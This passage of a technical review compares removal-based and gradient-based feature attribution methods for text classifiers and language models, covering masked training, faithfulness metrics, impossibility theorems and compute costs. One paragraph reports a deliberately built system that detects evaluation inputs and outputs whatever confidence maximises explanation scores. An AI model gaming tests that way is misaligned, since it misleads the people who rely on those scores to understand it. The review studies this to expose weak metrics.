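Hase and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual training, adds a copy of every training example that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. They keep the label even when a word like "not" is missing, because they argue that a good model will learn to give the most likely label for the words it can see. Ideally, its output would then equal an average over all the likely ways to fill the gaps. The model needs only one forward pass, whereas marginalisation needs many to estimate a similar average.

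The training cost little accuracy. Across six datasets, it fell by 0.7 points on average and by 1.5 at most.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways to remove tokens: deleting them, zeroing their embeddings, replacing them with the mask token, averaging over replacements suggested by BERT, and blocking the model's attention to them. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, assuming that a smaller drop meant the input was less unfamiliar to the model. With ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, accuracy dropped least when they used the mask token or blocked attention. Zeroing embeddings gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than using the mask token, and BERT's replacements often scored more than 10 points below the best method.

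The result for BERT's replacements is hard to interpret. The other methods used a majority vote over ten random removals per text, while this one used a single removal because it was so slow. Replacing 80% of a review with plausible words also adds new sentiment, which can mislead a classifier even if the text looks normal.

Counterfactual training had a much larger effect than the choice of replacement. For BERT on textual entailment, it raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the four replacement methods tested. The choice of replacement therefore matters much less for an analyst who can train the model this way.

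### Searching for the best set of words

Hase and colleagues' best search method, Parallel Local Search, looks for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness:

1. Fix the number of tokens in the set and draw ten random sets of that size.
2. Run the model on the text that each set defines and calculate the test score.
3. In each set, swap a random token for one outside it, skipping any set already tried.
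4. Keep the new set if it scores better, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then take the best set found.

A passage of 120 tokens has about $10^{16}$ possible sets of 12 tokens, so the search tries only a tiny fraction of them. On film reviews short enough to check every set, the search found the best possible sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of the best comprehensiveness. LIME fell about 3 to 4 points short.

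To compare methods fairly, Hase and colleagues allowed 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. LIME spent 996 on its samples and four on the final test, and integrated gradients ran 498 steps of one forward and one backward pass each. However, the tests use sets of four different sizes, and the search got 1,000 passes for each size. LIME ranks the words once and can use that ranking for every size, so the search had about four times as many passes in total. An appendix repeats the comparison with 250 passes per size. These are the comprehensiveness scores, in percentage points, for BERT models with counterfactual training (higher is better):

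| Dataset | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random search, 1,000 per size | Parallel Local Search, 1,000 per size | Parallel Local Search, 250 per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 43.2 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 12.2 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 | 32.0 |
| Clinical trial reports | 20.9 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 | 25.3 |
| Fact checking | 13.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 | 15.2 |
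| Reading comprehension | 11.8 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 | 17.5 |

Parallel Local Search beat LIME on four of the five datasets with the larger budget, but LIME won on four when the totals were equal. The search did better on sufficiency, beating LIME on all five datasets with the larger budget and on three with the smaller one. Its advantage therefore depends heavily on how much computation it gets, though the larger budget is a fair comparison for someone who needs a set of only one size.

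The same experiments contain the best evidence for masked training. In ordinary entailment models, random search found small sets of words that made the model slightly more confident than the full text, with an average sufficiency of −1.5 points. After counterfactual training, the figure was 15.4. On yes-or-no questions, random search's comprehensiveness score fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easy to push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1. A search on an ordinary model will therefore often find senseless fragments like the ones Feng and colleagues produced, and these will score well on the test.

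### Checking that masked text is familiar

Training on randomly masked text may not prepare a model for an explanation method that specifically removes the important words. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They left half of each training batch unmasked. For each example in the other half, they drew a percentage between 0% and 100% and masked about that percentage of the tokens at random. Accuracy on unmasked text did not fall on average, but training took more epochs, and some runs failed on artificial question-answering tasks.

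In the first test, every token was masked, leaving only the length of the text. A sensible model should then do about as well as always guessing the most common label. Ordinary classifiers did worse than this baseline, while classifiers trained on masked text reached it.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar next masked the tokens that each explanation method ranked highest and applied a statistical test called MaSF. For each unit in the network, MaSF takes the largest value across the tokens and compares it with the values from randomly masked validation texts. It then combines the results from all units and layers into one p-value, and a value below 0.05 marks the input as out of distribution. Only the classifiers trained on masked text passed consistently. A few datasets failed when every token was masked, which they attribute to the validation texts including few such examples. Passing is weaker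 evidence than failing, because no test of this kind can prove that an input is in distribution.

A model that accepts masked text makes faithfulness much cheaper to measure. The tester follows the same steps as in recursive ROAR but never retrains the model, so the result describes the classifier in use. These are the results on the same scale, where 0% is no better than random:

| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Grammaticality | Hospital records (anaemia) |
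|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, signed | 171% | 131% | 177% | 165% |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 106% | 77% | 28% | 162% |
| Occlusion, sign dropped | 55% | 40% | 58% | 49% |
| Integrated gradients, sign dropped | 45% | 35% | 30% | 52% |
| Plain gradients | 40% | 48% | 43% | 62% |

With signed scores, the tester starts by masking the words that support the label, which can make the model predict the wrong label. A wrong prediction is worse than having no text at all, so these results can exceed 100%.

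Signed occlusion did best in all four columns. Only a search that optimised the test itself did better on most of the datasets where the search was practical. But much of occlusion's lead comes from the sign. Without it, occlusion did worse than plain gradients on long reviews and hospital records. The test also favours occlusion, because both mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues say that masked training makes occlusion more faithful. This is plausible, but it rests more on theory than on a direct comparison, because they did not run the test on ordinary classifiers, where they consider it invalid.

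### If the test defines a good explanation

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) question the need for LIME or Shapley values. They argue that researchers design such methods on other grounds, then defend them by their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. If those scores measure quality, an analyst should search directly for the explanation that scores best on them.

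Zhou and Shah do this with beam search, which ranks the words from the top down to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over all numbers of removed words. It tries every word in first place and keeps the best 100 candidates. It then tries every remaining word in second place after each candidate, again keeps the best 100, and continues until it has ranked every word in the sentence. On film reviews of about 19 words, this took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one candidate took 0.4 seconds and still scored better than LIME on the same measure.

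The obvious objection to searching directly for high-scoring explanations is Goodhart's law. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a valid score can lose its validity as researchers design methods to raise it. Zhou and Shah looked for signs of this. Their explanations also needed the fewest deletions to change the predicted label, and still scored well after noise was added to the rankings. These checks are not very independent of the original score, though, because they also delete words from the same model's input.

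A better check used planted evidence. Zhou and Shah gave reviews random labels, then inserted text or swapped common words such as "a" and "the" to match each label, so that a model could learn only from those changes. The last three columns show the share of planted words among the top-ranked words:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sentence added for both labels | Sentence added for one label | Words swapped for both labels |
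|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Shapley values | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Beam search wins clearly on the two scores it optimises but on only one of the three planted tests. Plain gradients, which are far behind on the first two scores, beat it on another planted test. No method can optimise the planted tests directly because that would require knowing which words the researchers changed. The search's higher comprehensiveness did not reliably mean that it found more of the real evidence, though its explanations were not bad.

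Hase and colleagues discuss another problem with optimising sufficiency. Suppose a network counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search may return only a single 8, because that is enough to preserve the answer, even though the network counted every digit. They blame the objective rather than the search. This is correct, but it counts against Zhou and Shah's proposal to define a good explanation by such an objective.

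The scores can also rise without any change to the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a full review, only the highlighted words, or the review without them. Full reviews went to the original classifier. For the other two kinds of input, the system output whatever confidence gave the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65. Accuracy on full reviews stayed the same. Such a system would have to be built deliberately, but it shows that a model's behaviour on full texts doesn't determine these scores.

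Optimising a test is therefore a reasonable way to produce explanations, provided that someone then checks them with a different kind of test. This condition is easy to overlook. For example, *DeepFaith* (2025) trains a network on explanations filtered by ten faithfulness measures and reports that the network beats other methods on the average of ten faithfulness measures, which is weak evidence that its explanations are right.

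### Explaining a different model

If a company retrains a model on masked text to explain it, the explanations describe the retrained version, so they apply to the model people use only if the company deploys that version. The original and retrained models can differ considerably. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, accuracy hardly changed, but comprehensiveness scores fell by as much as 24 points. Madsen and colleagues accept that developers have to plan for explanations before they deploy a model.

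*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains a network to output, along with each prediction, a set of input features sufficient for it. For text generation, *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) fine-tunes models such as GPT-2 on contexts with missing words, because they otherwise predict poorly from incomplete text. A greedy search then adds one context word at a time until the model's original prediction is again its most likely next word.

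Customers who reach a large model only through a provider's interface can't retrain it at all. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, offer a cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits $z$:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The analyst fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected output for a masked input matches the label the model gave the complete input. The correction works best with a separate $W$ and $b$ for each fraction of missing features. Sridhar and colleagues tested it on medical images, tables and questions, using Llama-3.1-8B for the questions, and found that it often matched or outperformed retraining.

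Their measure compares how often the model predicts each label on masked and on complete inputs. A correction could restore those frequencies and still get many individual texts wrong, so this is only indirect evidence of better explanations. They found that the correction improved sufficiency for LIME and Shapley values, but report this for brain scans, not text. MCal also needs the model's logits, which some providers withhold, and it may overfit when there are many possible labels, as when a model chooses the next token from its whole vocabulary.

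## How removal-based explanations compare with gradient-based ones

Bastings and colleagues used four methods to explain a BERT classifier's rating of a film review. The size of the gradient ranked the word "eastwood" first, integrated gradients put it in the middle, and input times gradient and LIME ranked it last. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to link names with a label would not know what to conclude from these rankings. The three gradient-based methods disagreed with each other, while LIME, the only one of the four that removes words, gave "eastwood" the same rank as input times gradient. Harbecke and Alt similarly found that OLM's scores had almost no correlation with input times gradient and a weak one with integrated gradients.

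### The early case for gradients

The strongest early evidence for gradient-based methods comes from Atanasova and colleagues. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on textual entailment, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets, with five copies of each network from different random starts. They then compared three removal-based methods (occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values) with three gradient-based ones (saliency, input times gradient and guided backpropagation) on five properties:

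- agreement with the words that annotators marked as important
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- faithfulness, measured by masking the top-scored words in steps of 10%
- whether two copies of a network that process a text similarly also produce similar scores for it
- whether two texts that one network processes similarly get similar scores

For the last two, they compared the networks' internal activations. They scaled every property to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the five. These are the averages for BERT, where higher is better:

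| Method | Entailment | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Input times gradient, plain average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Saliency, Euclidean norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

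Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are the best for all the models and tasks they studied. A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and dataset, while LIME came first in two and occlusion in none.

The film reviews are a reason to be careful with these averages. Random scores averaged 0.517 on them, well above occlusion and slightly above Shapley values, so a method can get a fairly high average without using any information about the model. The average also gives plausibility (agreement with annotators) the same weight as faithfulness.

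On faithfulness alone, gradients still did better on two of the three datasets. In this test, a lower area means performance fell sooner. For BERT on entailment, the area was 37.1 for input times gradient with the norm, 48.1 for LIME, 55.2 for occlusion and 56.1 for random scores. The order was the same on tweets. But on film reviews, the best gradient-based method got 49.1 and random scores got 49.3, so no method clearly beat chance. Occlusion got 69.0, much worse than chance.

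Redundant evidence could make occlusion uninformative on long reviews, but that last figure is still hard to explain, because masking the words that occlusion ranks highest did less damage than masking random ones. The test set had only 199 reviews, results varied by several points between copies of the network, and occlusion replaced words with zero while the test used a mask token. I would not put much weight on this one result, but the gap on the other two datasets is too large to dismiss in the same way.

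Removal-based methods did better at predicting the model's confidence. After Atanasova and colleagues balanced the entailment data so that low-confidence predictions were as common as high-confidence ones, the average error was 0.158 for Shapley values, 0.224 for occlusion, 0.258 for input times gradient with the norm and 0.276 for random scores. They expected this because removal-based scores are changes in the model's output.

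### What the Euclidean norm changes

In the table, input times gradient scored 0.796 on entailment with the norm and 0.364 with the plain average. The version with the average did worse than occlusion on entailment and tweets.

A little algebra shows why the two versions differ so much. Let $e_{id}$ be dimension $d$ of word $i$'s embedding and $g_{id}$ the derivative of the output with respect to it. If the model is close to linear, setting the whole embedding to zero lowers the output by about

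$$\sum_d e_{id}\, g_{id}.$$

The plain average is this sum divided by the number of dimensions. It is therefore an estimate of the occlusion score, with the same sign and on a smaller scale. The norm is

$$\sqrt{\sum_d (e_{id}\, g_{id})^2},$$

which is never negative. Suppose a word has two dimensions whose products are +3 and −3. The sum is 0 and the norm is 4.2. Removing the word from a linear model would change nothing, but the output is sensitive to both dimensions.

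Cancellation between positive and negative values seems to explain the average's poor results better than the smoothing that Atanasova and colleagues suggest. Saliency averages just as many values, but by the usual definition it takes their absolute values first, so they can't cancel. It scored about the same with the average (0.772) as with the norm (0.781).

The study therefore compares two kinds of score as well as two families of method. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values show whether a word pushed the output up or down, whereas the gradient norm shows only how sensitive the output is to the word. The norm may well be better at finding the words that matter, but a developer can't use it to learn whether "eastwood" made the review look positive or negative.

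### Finding planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues' planted tokens provide a cleaner test, because the researchers know which words determine the label. They used three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They made one version of each dataset for each kind of shortcut: a single token, a token that works only when another is present, and an ordered pair. This table gives the precision of the main methods, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. A precision of 1 means the planted tokens always ranked at the top.

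| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, plain average | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Input times gradient, signed | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The simplest method, the size of the gradient, was almost perfect with BERT but second worst in the table with the LSTM. Input times gradient did poorly with BERT and well with the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

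LIME came second with both networks, so it is the safest choice here for someone who can't check which method suits a model. It was weaker when the shortcut needed two tokens. On long reviews with BERT, where one token mattered only beside another, LIME had a precision of 0.77. But finding both tokens meant reading down to the 97th word in its ranking on average, compared with the second word for the gradient norm. LIME usually ranked one planted token near the top but sometimes ranked the other far down.

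The type of shortcut also changed the results within one network. In the LSTM, signed input times gradient found every single-token shortcut, but its precision on long reviews fell to 0.35 when the shortcut required two tokens, a weakness that a test with only single-token shortcuts would have missed.

This is good evidence that gradients can be very faithful for BERT. But it leaves a large gap in the comparison between removal-based and gradient-based methods, because LIME was the only removal-based method tested. Zhou and Shah's planted tests included occlusion, which did slightly better than plain gradients on two tests and worse on the third.

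### Two impossibility theorems

Some limits apply however good the experiment is. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied what someone can infer from scores about how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline:

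$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[f(X)\right].$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$, $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs, which may be a single input such as all zeros. A method is linear if a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature.

An invented example with one feature shows the problem. The feature's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 2. Between those values, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. A complete method has to give the feature a score of 1 in both models, because each output is 1 higher at the actual value than at the baseline. But a small increase in the feature from its actual value raises model A's output and lowers model B's, so the score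 can't show which will happen. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the other features can't change this one's score when the model adds their effects.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the worst possible model. Ignoring the scores and rejecting at random with probability $q$ gives a specificity of $1-q$ and a sensitivity of $q$, which sum to 1. No test that uses only complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

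The theorem holds when the feature can vary on both sides of its actual value, the baseline includes values outside the small range in question, and the family of models is flexible enough to contain many piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually flexible enough. But for a linear model, most methods give the right answer.

The theorem doesn't favour either family, because Shapley values, which come from removing words, and integrated gradients, which come from derivatives, are both complete and linear. The plain gradient and occlusion are not complete. In the example, the plain gradient separates the models, with a slope of 0.5 in model A and −1 in model B, but it is reliable only for very small changes.

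Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first choosing the question, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Occlusion does this when the question is how deleting a word affects the model's output.

This theorem gives reason for caution about explanations of text models, but it doesn't settle the question. It assumes features that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. It also concerns the worst case. They found failures on average too, in experiments on eight datasets, but these contained tables and images rather than text.

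*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the proof checker Lean has verified the argument. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof assumes only that equally good models exist that rely on the features differently. Suppose one training run produces a classifier that relies on "awful" and another produces one that relies on "terrible". A faithful ranking has to change between the two, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two words tied, which makes the ranking incomplete. The theorem applies to both removal-based and gradient-based rankings, so a method that gives different rankings for two training runs may be describing both correctly.

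### Comparisons on newer language models

The more recent comparisons use models that generate text, and most of them accompany a new method. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed theirs because a gradient can be zero where a larger change would still move the output. The score of token $i$ for a generated token is

$$M_i\left(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\right).$$

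$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that attention passes on to the prediction. $S_i$ measures sensitivity using second derivatives, which show how the slope changes. $I_i$ measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the token is masked. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 by default. HETA is both gradient-based and removal-based, since $S_i$ uses derivatives and $I_i$ is a form of occlusion.

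They tested it with Soft-NC and Soft-NS on three text generation tasks that Zhao and Shan had used for ReAGent. These are the Soft-NC results averaged over the tasks, where higher is better:

| Method | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Phi-3, 14 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.60 | 1.63 | 0.13 |
| ReAGent | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
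| HETA | 7.77 | 8.17 | 7.40 |

Pramanik and colleagues' results don't support their claim that ReAGent consistently ranks second. Integrated gradients scored higher than ReAGent on every task with GPT-J and Phi-3, and far lower with Llama. On Soft-NS, integrated gradients had the higher average with all three models, mostly because of one biography-writing task. Zhao and Shan, using the same measures and tasks, had found that ReAGent ranked first on nearly every average.

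The Llama results also look odd. Integrated gradients scored exactly 0.13 on all three tasks, and each of three other methods also had identical scores across the tasks. Averages from three separate tasks would rarely be identical, so the apparent sharp drop in integrated gradients' performance on the largest model needs checking before anyone relies on it.

HETA's lead is very large, but Huang and Chan showed that Soft-NC and Soft-NS depend on how large a method's scores are on average, and Pramanik and colleagues don't correct for this. For their second test, they joined a piece of a story to a science passage, asked a question about the science, and had two OpenAI models mark the words that support the answer. The measure scales all scores to add up to one, then subtracts the total for the story from the total for the relevant part. HETA's scores are never negative, so the result can't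 exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for HETA with GPT-J and 3.60 for ReAGent. These figures must be on a different scale from the one the paper defines. The test also measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it checks whether the scores match what other models marked as relevant.

The results are much closer on Huang and Chan's corrected measures. In the sufficiency version, input times gradient averaged 0.504 with one model and 0.467 with the other. Value Zeroing, which blanks out a token's representation inside the network, averaged 0.495 and 0.463, ReAGent 0.459 and 0.419, and random scores 0.427 and 0.365. In the comprehensiveness version, input times gradient scored higher than Value Zeroing with the first model (0.878 to 0.766) and lower with the second (0.493 to 0.516). Without the yes-or-no questions, which produced the outlying values, it also scored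 lower with the first model (0.55 to 0.57). These results show no general advantage for either family.

Shilpika and colleagues compared the widest range of familiar methods. They ran occlusion, LIME, ReAGent, input times gradient and GradSHAP alongside their own probabilistic score on six models, from GPT-2 with 137 million parameters to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. Besides comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion test, they measured infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict the size of a change. With $a_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $R$ for a random set of altered tokens, it is

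$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\Big(\sum_{i \in R} a_i - \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

If two altered tokens have scores of 0.3 and 0.2 and the output falls by 0.4, the error is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. Lower values are better. Occlusion scores are already on the right scale for this test because they are differences in output, but gradient norms may not be.

Shilpika and colleagues report that their method was better than the others or close to them in most cases. They show the results only as plots, and they used seven prompts, which is too few to rank six methods. They also could not run ReAGent on Llama with their software. The deletion test replaces tokens, which may favor a method that averages over replacements. The study's choice of methods and measures is more useful than its ranking.

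Two other recent papers are less relevant to this comparison. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) rank tokens by how a model's internal values develop along the text, and report far better results than integrated gradients and SHAP on fine-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. But they used GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that relies on gradients, so the comparison includes no ordinary removal-based method. They also judged the rankings against a list of important words from GPT-4.1, which again tests plausibility. Walker and Ewetz combined scores across the steps of a model's reasoning, and this improved on all five underlying methods in all 40 tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 8 billion parameters, so for long answers, how an analyst combines the scores may matter as much as the method that produces them.

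| Study | Removal-based methods compared | Gradient-based methods compared | Place of the researchers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramanik and colleagues | ReAGent, ContextCite | Integrated gradients | First throughout |
| Huang and Chan | Value Zeroing, ReAGent | Four, including integrated gradients | First on comprehensiveness, not on sufficiency |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Occlusion, LIME, ReAGent | Input times gradient, GradSHAP | First or close in most cases |
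| Joshi and colleagues | None | Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP | First |

Researchers who introduce a method nearly always rank it first on at least one measure. This can happen without dishonesty, because they know their own method best, they choose the tests, and a method that failed would probably not become a paper. They have less at stake when they compare the other methods with each other, so those comparisons are more informative. In *Noiser*, for example, occlusion was only a baseline, but it beat every gradient-based method on average.

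### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Jin and colleagues tested word scores using the same measure and the same kind of classifier throughout. With BERT, GradSHAP clearly beat occlusion on film reviews but clearly lost to it on relations between people and organisations. Researchers using only one of these datasets would have confidently concluded that whichever method won there was better.

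Keeping or dropping the signs of the scores can also change which method does better. In Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masking test on long film reviews, occlusion did far better than plain gradients when its scores kept their signs and somewhat worse when they did not. But signs can hurt when the goal is to find every word that matters. If a method gives "interesting" a negative score in "not interesting", a signed ranking will put the word at the bottom even though the model uses it. Atanasova and colleagues compared signed occlusion scores with unsigned gradient norms, so the signs may account for part of the difference they found.

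The results of removal-based methods also depend on what replaces the removed token. When Bastings and colleagues tested LIME on short reviews with BERT, its precision for a token that mattered only alongside another was 0.88 with the unknown-word token as the replacement, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. They think the unknown-word token worked better because the classifier had seen it during its final training and had not seen the mask token. Among gradient-based methods, only the simplest avoid this choice. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and on single-token shortcuts in long reviews, its precision with BERT was 0.99 with a mask-token baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding.

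Settings also matter, particularly for methods that need a lot of computation. Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps and two runs because it was so slow. Zhao and Shan had used three runs, and their process took more than 100 steps with every model. ReAGent's poor results in the newer comparison may therefore be a weak guide to how it would perform with more computation, although they are fair for someone working within the same limits.

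A fair test of the two families would handle the signs of scores the same way for both, try several replacements and baselines, and use inputs in which the researchers already know which words matter. Bastings and colleagues came closest, but they tested only BERT and an LSTM and didn't include occlusion. The newer studies include much larger models, but they judge the methods by altering inputs or by comparing scores with words that other models picked out. The gradient norm has strong support as a way to find important words for BERT classifiers, but the evidence doesn't yet favour either family for large generative models.

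## Counting the cost and the sampling error

ReAGent was so slow that Huang and Chan had to limit its steps and runs. Choices like these determine how long an explanation takes and, for methods that draw random samples, how precise the scores are.

The table shows how many times each method runs the classifier to explain one prediction for a 20-word sentence, with one token per word:

| Method | Setting | Calculation | Classifier passes |
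|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | 1 + 2 | about 3 |
| Occlusion | Single words | 20 + 1 | 21 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 steps | 50 × 3 | about 150 |
| Input marginalisation | Ten likeliest words per gap | 20 × 10 | 200 |
| Shapley values by permutation sampling | 25 orderings | 25 × 20 | about 500 |
| Input marginalisation | Probability cut-off of 10⁻³ | 20 × 33 | about 660 |
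| SOC | Single words, 20 samples | 20 × 20 × 2 | 800 |
| LIME | 1,000 altered texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| SOC | Full tree, 20 samples | 39 × 20 × 2 | 1,560 |
| Input marginalisation | Probability cut-off of 10⁻⁵ | 20 × 791 | about 15,820 |
| Exact Shapley values | Every subset of the words | 2²⁰ | 1,048,576 |

Occlusion runs the model once on the full sentence and once for each word, with that word removed. SOC needs two passes per sample, one with the phrase and one with padding in its place. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples as a compromise between speed and quality, which makes 40 passes per phrase. A tree that joins 20 words two at a time has 39 nodes to score (20 words and 19 joins), which takes 1,560 passes. SOC could skip 38 of these because the top node is the whole sentence and has no neighbours to resample.

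Permutation sampling adds the 20 words one at a time in each ordering. The full sentence and the empty input are the same in every ordering, so a program that runs each of them only once needs just 477 passes.

The figures for LIME and the gradient-based methods depend on assumed settings. Hase and colleagues gave LIME about 1,000 passes, but its default for text is 5,000. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass if it also computes derivatives for the model's parameters. An explanation doesn't need those derivatives, and a program that skips them would compute the plain gradient with about as much arithmetic as two forward passes.

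The methods that resample words also have to run a language model. Input marginalisation adds only 20 passes for the sentence, because one BERT pass per gap gives the probability of every word in the vocabulary. SOC needs much more computation. Neighbouring words depend on each other, so a language model normally chooses them one at a time. Scoring 20 words, with 20 samples each and 10 neighbours per sample, requires up to 4,000 choices. Jin and colleagues used a small LSTM, which needs little compute for each choice. If BERT made the choices, each would take a full forward pass, so the resampling would take up to 4,000 passes, five times the classifier's 800.

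### Passes and seconds

The number of passes is only a rough guide to the running time. A graphics processor can run many altered sentences in one batch, and a 20-word sentence uses so little of its capacity that all 21 occlusion inputs may take hardly longer than one. Once the processor is full, the time grows with the number of inputs. When Yang and colleagues timed KernelSHAP on a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, 25 altered texts took 1.9 seconds and 200 took only 3.5, but 2,000 took 33 and 8,000 took 123.

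Some methods are easier to batch than others. LIME and KernelSHAP can generate all their altered texts in advance. SOC can run its 800 classifier inputs together, but only after the language model has generated the neighbours. HEDGE and ReAGent need the results of each step before starting the next.

Running time also depends on the software. On textual entailment, permutation sampling with 25 orderings took 128 seconds per example, while KernelSHAP with 8,000 altered texts took 89. Permutation sampling was slower even though it needs fewer passes on most entailment examples, since 25 orderings exceed 8,000 passes only when the input is longer than 320 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute the slowness to adding words one step at a time. But a program that has drawn an ordering already knows every input it will need, so it doesn't have to wait for one pass to finish before starting the next.

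### How many replacement words are enough

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. Trying every one in each of 20 gaps would take 610,440 passes, nearly all of them for words that hardly affect the average. Kim and colleagues therefore skip words whose probability is below a cut-off, and divide the weighted sum by the total probability of the words they keep. They compared the resulting scores with those from the full vocabulary:

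| Words kept | Average number per gap | Correlation with full scores | Passes for 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 10⁻⁶ | 3,186 | 0.9999 | 63,720 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁵ | 791 | 0.9999 | 15,820 |
| Probability above 10⁻⁴ | 171 | 0.9988 | 3,420 |
| Probability above 10⁻³ | 33 | 0.9928 | 660 |
| 1,000 likeliest | 1,000 | 0.9958 | 20,000 |
| 100 likeliest | 100 | 0.9823 | 2,000 |

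Kim and colleagues chose a cut-off of 10⁻⁵. Raising it to 10⁻³ requires 24 times fewer passes and lowers the correlation by only 0.007, which seems a worthwhile trade-off for most purposes.

A probability cut-off also works better than a fixed number of words. The cut-off kept an average of 33 words per gap and gave a higher correlation than using the 100 most likely words in every gap. This is probably because the number of plausible words varies so much between gaps. "___ air balloons" has essentially one candidate, while "a ___ film" has hundreds.

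Skipping rare words changes the average very little because the classifier's output is always between 0 and 1. If the skipped words have a total probability of $q$, leaving them out changes the average by at most $q$, so losing 3% of the probability moves it by at most 0.03. The score can change more when the method uses log-odds, as Kim and colleagues do.

### Why random error shrinks slowly

Cutting off the list of replacements introduces a small, fixed error. Random sampling introduces an error that changes from run to run. Suppose a method averages $K$ independent samples, each with standard deviation $\sigma$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has variance $K\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$, which leaves a typical error of

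$$\sqrt{\frac{K\sigma^2}{K^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Averaging more samples reduces the error because samples that are too high partly cancel samples that are too low. The error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many passes, and getting one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

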